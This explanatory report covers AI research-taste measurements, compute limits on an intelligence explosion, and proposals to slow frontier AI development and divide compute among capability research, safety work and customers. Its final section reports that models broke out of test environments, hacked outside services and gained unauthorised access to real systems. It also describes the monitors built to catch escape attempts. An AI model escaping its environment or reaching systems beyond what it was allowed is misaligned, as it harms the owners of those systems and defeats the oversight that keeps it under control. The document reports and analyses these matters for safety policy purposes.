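Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by comparing AI models with human experts on the same research problems. They wrote eight tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test planned the experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments, which kept coding skill from affecting the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 and a limit of 120 hours in all.

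Twenty-four researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the tasks under the same limits. A model that matches the best human score on a task in half the GPU time has a compute multiplier of 2, meaning its taste is as useful as doubling the speed of the lab's chips.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final result has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models match the experts much sooner but are not pulling ahead of them as quickly.

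Jaffe and Sherburn measured the return on inference spending by running Opus 5.0 with different amounts of reasoning. In the most intensive version, the model had to keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This version's multiplier was 1.38 times that of the next most intensive version, and its total cost was 53% higher. The interval for the 1.38 ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

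If the gain is real, it matters more for larger experiments. The extra thinking cost roughly $140 per attempt and would save about 11 of the 40 GPU-hours, worth less than $30. At the same 28% saving, the thinking would pay for itself in experiments using more than about 200 GPU-hours. Frontier labs run far larger experiments, so they may gain much more from extra inference than the test suggests.

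Other results suggest that the multiplier overstates how close AI is to replacing researchers. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 final model submissions they classified by originality had an essential component that was new to the literature. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. The test doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on.

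Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into the AI Futures model, using the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its builders. The chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend less than a year old continues, that it holds for experiments on thousands of chips, and that the skills they didn't test improve just as fast.

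They also added taste to the acceleration condition, which Cunningham and colleagues had left for later work. At the recent rate, each point on the capabilities index makes experiment compute about 15% more productive. If AI did all the research, AI 2027's late-2027 split between experiments and AI researchers would then meet the condition if γ were above about 0.17, as it is in most of the estimated range. If a third of research spending still went to people, the condition would hold only in the upper half of the range, and nowhere in the range once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

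### Does experiment compute limit the gain?

The value of more AI researchers depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models a lab that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The next table shows what the lab would gain if its experiment compute stayed the same, for three ways of combining labour and compute. The calculation gives labour and compute equal weight and ignores the problems of coordinating so many researchers.

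| How labour and experiment compute combine | Research output |
|---|---|
| In fixed proportions, so that neither helps without the other | unchanged |
| As slight complements, with the AI Futures model's middle setting | about 13 times |
| Cobb–Douglas, so that a given percentage rise in either always adds the same percentage to output | 30 times |

The need for experiment compute reduces the gain from AI researchers in every case, but eliminates it only if labour and compute must be used in fixed proportions. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, uses the Cobb–Douglas form and assumes that AI never automates quite all of the work. When AI does 99% of tasks, research labour can rise at most 100-fold, because people still do the last 1%. With equal weights on labour and compute, a 100-fold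 rise would make research ten times as productive.

The evidence doesn't show which form is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* used changes in the relative prices of labour and experiment compute to estimate how easily labour can replace that compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive. The builders of the AI Futures model are also very uncertain. Their 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from about 2 to 200 times.

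One reason to expect a tight limit is that some algorithms only show their value at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. If so, better algorithms would eventually stop helping a lab that no longer added compute, however many AI researchers it had. But researchers may have found large-scale methods because growing labs needed them. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for other kinds of improvement.

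*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* similarly notes that, in research generally, a lab with a vast supply of AI labour could move to projects that need more thinking and fewer chips, though the model does not include this. Better research taste also eases the compute limit without taking chips from customers.

Taking chips from customers would help much less. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic already used about 73% of its compute for purposes other than serving paying customers. Moving the rest to research would have added at most 37% to research compute, and the company would have lost its revenue. A lab that uses a larger share of its compute to serve customers could move more, but this would be a one-time gain.

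Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs test the limit directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. This would be expensive, so they propose cheaper alternatives, such as varying only the amount of AI labour or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

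## Dividing compute when development is slowed

A lab can choose to slow the research that makes its models more capable, or a government can require it to, so that people have more time to make AI safe. The lab can then use the freed chips to serve customers or do safety research, or leave them idle. Safety research is work on understanding, testing and controlling AI models. So far this report has counted it in the research share, but this section separates it from capability research.

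Safety research takes little compute today. Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, according to Gan, which would be roughly 4% of all its compute. The estimate relies on best-effort labels. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to safety work on superintelligent AI, spread over four years. In a 2024 article, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. At Anthropic, a third of research compute would be about a quarter of all compute.

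### A proposal to move compute to customers

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four rules the US government could impose on developers.

| Rule | Example | What happens to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No work on improving frontier models | Outside customers get all of it |
| Compute minimums | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | Capability research gets at most 5% |
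| Older models only | AI used for research must have finished training at least nine months earlier | The company decides |
| Risk limit | Less than 1% existential risk a month for each company | The company decides, within the limit |

The group would start with a pause, because it is the easiest rule to enforce, and replace it once auditors are ready for a better rule. It prefers the risk limit in the long run but thinks a government could easily manage that limit badly. It would use either the compute minimums or the older-model rule, not both.

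Under the compute minimums, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that secretly used those chips for capability research would pay for it alone but have to share the results with its competitors. Auditors would therefore not need to decide which experiments count as safety research, which the group considers very difficult because most research mixes safety and capability work. But if researchers know that rivals will see their work, they may avoid testing the company's real code. The group would therefore start the safety minimum at about 5%, allow some exceptions, and raise it to about 25% once the arrangement works.

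The group is confident that strict limits should begin when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether strict limits would help now.

A 70% minimum would be a large change for some labs. Paying customers got at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic would have to give them about 2.6 times as much.

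### Repeating the same research a year late

The result that a lab starting a year late needs only an eighth of its compute to follow the full-speed research path comes from a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan. The lab's compute K grows at a constant rate G, and its capability F rises with research compute:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(Gt)

increase in F per month = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

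Here x is the share of compute used for capability research. F is the model's capability, which runs from 0, when AI can automate all software engineering, to 1, when AI is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The function φ is the productivity of research with a model of capability F, and in the paper's scenario it rises tenfold between these two points. As in Gan's study of competing labs, ε is one half, and a lab at full speed with half its compute in capability research takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second.

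A lab that starts τ months late can follow the same path with a smaller share, x₀ × e^(−Gτ), because

x₀ × e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

The left side is the late lab's research compute u months after it starts. The right side is the research compute that a lab starting on time would have had at the same stage. Since they are equal, the late lab reaches every milestone exactly τ months late. If compute quadruples each year, a one-year delay divides the research share by four, from a half to an eighth. This holds for any values of φ and ε, so the lab doesn't need to know how strongly research progress depends on compute.

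| Start delayed by | Compute grows fourfold a year | Threefold a year | Twofold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 17% | 25% |
| 24 months | 3% | 6% | 12.5% |

The lab doesn't recover the lost year this way. It could recover part of it by going back to using half its compute for research. After a one-year pause, it would then finish only about five months behind the original date, because it would have four times as much compute as before, but it would also pass through the most dangerous stages faster.

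The same equations give a rough estimate of the delay from the AI Futures Project's compute minimums. The group assumes that published safety research would help capability about as much as another 5% of compute, which makes the effective research share 10%. The lab would then finish about ten months late.

The catch-up result depends on compute growing at the same rate while the lab waits. Anthropic's compute spending grew fourfold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, but Gan treats that as a fast case. Investors might also put in less money if a lab stopped improving its models.

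The lab must also have a year to spare. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The paper treats the one-year limit as fixed and doesn't model how a rival would respond.

### What the delay costs customers

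Suppose the lab gives all its compute to safety research for some months while capability stands still, and then repeats the full-speed path with a smaller research share. The paper calculates how much this reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which it defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI:

danger per month = (danger of running the current model + danger of each gain × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

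S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the danger. Slower progress does not change the danger of each gain in capability, but it means the lab runs each model for longer.

Safety knowledge grows in proportion to

0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

When a lab devotes the usual 5% of its compute to safety, half of what it learns comes from studying the models it already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half has steeply diminishing returns to compute. Raising the safety share from 5% to 100% makes the lab learn only about 2.7 times as fast.

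Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. The paper infers the effect from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% under a strict risk limit. It treats the strict limit as a one-year pause, which implies that a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later danger. The next table uses this 8.3% figure.

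| Plan | Research, safety and customer shares after the initial phase | Customer services lost over two years | Over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50%, 5%, 45% | none | none | 75% |
| 12 months of safety research, then most compute for safety | 12.5%, 87.5%, 0% | all | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months of safety research, then most compute for customers | 12.5%, 5%, 82.5% | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
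| 7.5 months of safety research, then a mix | 21%, 40%, 39% | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |

The five-year losses look small because compute keeps growing, so customers receive most of the five years' services in the later years. At full speed, services over five years are worth nearly 14 times as much as services over two years.

Under the safest plan, a lab serves no customers for 30 months, which conflicts with the assumption that compute quadruples every year. If Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending of nearly $10 billion grew fourfold a year for 30 months, it would total about $900 billion, over three times what the company had raised from investors, including its share sale. A lab with no customers would have to get all of that money from other sources. The plans that serve customers after the initial phase are more plausible, but they also stop all sales for 7.5 to 12 months.

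The safety figures are just as uncertain. If safety research is half as productive as the paper assumes, no division of compute keeps monthly danger under the paper's limit (about 1.6% for each of three companies) and also reaches every milestone within a year of the full-speed date. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down by putting 7.7% of compute into capability research and 25% into safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer running each dangerous model.

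The paper also differs from the AI Futures Project on when to slow down. The group mainly criticizes its own compute minimums for adding most of the extra time early, when models are weaker. It would rather have that time late, when the danger is greater and smarter AI can help with safety. In the paper's scenario, an early pause works better because what researchers learn early protects every later model. A one-year pause at the start, with the freed research compute going to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe in that scenario by 60 percentage points.

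Delaying a pause is clearly better than pausing at once only if safety research becomes three times as productive with stronger models and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. Pausing in month 9 then works best, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. The best time to pause therefore depends largely on how well lessons from weak models apply to strong ones, which nobody knows yet.

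### Who should give up compute for safety

More safety research during development means taking compute from customers, from capability research, or from both. Gan compares these sources by how much danger each removes for the same loss to customers. The value customers get each month is

√(model quality × usable share × total compute)

discounted at 3% a year. The usable share is the share customers receive, up to a cap on how much they can absorb. Because of the square root, the last unit of compute they use is worth half as much to them as the average unit.

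The regulator in Gan's model tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe under two limits. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have had during an 18-month takeoff at full speed, which is about two months' worth.

The best division gives the next unit of compute the same value in every use:

value of capability × extra progress = remaining danger × extra safety knowledge = value placed on services × extra services

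The middle term falls over time, because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. The value of serving customers rises, as each percentage point of compute buys more and better answers. With square-root returns, this gives

safety share ÷ customer share ∝ (A × σ ÷ v)²

where A is the remaining danger, σ is the productivity of safety research, and v measures how valuable it is to serve customers at that date. With Gan's numbers, the ratio should fall by at least 10% a month while no limit on the shares applies. A lab should therefore do most of its extra safety research early.

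| Source of the extra safety compute | Research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers, with fixed shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers, mostly early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Capability research, if customers can never use more than 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

In the third plan, the early phase lasts about a year. Letting the shares change more often lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 51%. Also allowing cuts to research lowers it by less than one more percentage point, so at this budget the timing of safety research matters more than where its compute comes from. A larger reduction would require much deeper cuts to customers' services. If customers lost 69% of their services during takeoff, the best plan would lower the chance of catastrophe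 to about 21%.

Where the compute should come from depends on how much customers could use once capability research ends. If they could use more than 63.5% of the total, customers alone should give up compute now, because cutting research would delay the point at which its chips are freed for them. If they could use less than that, the delay would matter little to them, and capability research should give up compute as well.

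This 63.5% threshold changes a lot when the assumptions change. If a lab already puts more than 64% of its compute into capability research, research is the better source of compute however much customers can absorb, because each percentage point taken from a large research share causes less delay. Gan argues that Anthropic, at 73% or more, is in this position, but acknowledges that the figure includes free users and internal use, so its true research share could be below 64%. OpenAI's share in 2025 was between 49% and 60%, so in the model, whether it should take compute from customers or from research would still depend on how much its customers could absorb.

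The square root is also an assumption. If extra compute loses value to customers faster than the square root implies, cutting research becomes the better source of compute, and if it loses value more slowly, taking compute from customers becomes better. Lowering the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25% doesn't change the answer. Early safety research at customers' expense then reduces that chance to about 14%, and the threshold stays at 63.5%.

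### Would customers use the extra compute?

The AI Futures Project presents customer inference as a way for companies to keep earning money while they do less research, but selling more of it might not raise their revenue much. Gan cites a 2025 estimate by Demirer and colleagues that demand for tokens rises by just over 1% in the short run when the price falls by 1%. At that rate, Anthropic would have to cut prices by about 60% to sell 2.6 times as many tokens, and its revenue would hardly change. It could sell some of the extra compute at current prices if customers were still waiting for capacity, and demand may respond more strongly to price cuts over several years.

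Under the AI Futures Project's pause, companies would have to leave idle any compute they could not sell to customers. They would still owe most of their contract payments, and they would probably order fewer chips later. Compute would then grow more slowly, so a lab that resumed research would need a larger share of its compute to follow the path it would have taken at full speed.

The group warns that if an international agreement kept large amounts of compute out of research and then collapsed, developers could use all of it for research at once and cause a very fast takeoff. It is less concerned about rules within one country, which would probably last a year or so.

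### Could anyone check the split?

Auditors can measure how much compute a lab has, and cloud providers can tell training from inference. It would be harder to tell whether the inference serves customers or the lab's own AI researchers. A lab could also pay an outside company to generate training data with the lab's model, which would count as serving a customer while helping to build the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It would also give auditors about as much access as privileged employees have. Companies could still generate a large stock of training data before a pause began.

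Labs do not keep the records needed to audit how they divide compute. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord, promising to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. The accord does not specify how much compute should go to safety research or who should give it up.

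Misclassifying research could matter more than misjudging how well safety research works. Gan considers a regulator who must set fixed shares of compute before knowing how safety research works. If customers can use all the freed compute, the chance of catastrophe in the worst case is 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed regulator could achieve with fixed shares. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capability would remove that gap, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

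### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, though no rule required it. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI said it responded by pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and that it used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring.

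OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold after that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI had evidence that Astra, the model it was preparing to release, might reach the level of cyber-attack ability that its safety rules call Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason before. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew that promise in February 2026.

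Anthropic later disclosed pauses of its own. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company paused outside cyber-security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

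Neither company appears to have said where the freed compute went. Anthropic said it moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and that some researchers who normally work on pre-training took on security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI said that smaller training runs and tests continued while its largest run waited, but it didn't say whether they used the chips reserved for that run.

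Some of the compute may have gone to monitoring. Fortune (2026) describes an OpenAI system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model if nobody resolves the alert in time. Anthropic built a similar system that scans a model's actions as it works and blocks attempts to escape. Both systems use compute, but the companies have not said how much.

Most of the freed compute probably stayed in research. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that each company paused only the parts of development it could not trust. A lab that does this can move the freed chips to other experiments, so the share of compute it uses to serve users need not rise. Under the AI Futures Project's pause, by contrast, all the compute would go to serving customers.

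Short pauses like these also free very little compute in the long run. By the catch-up equation, a lab that stopped all capability research for two weeks could then repeat its original path with about 47% of its compute instead of 50%.
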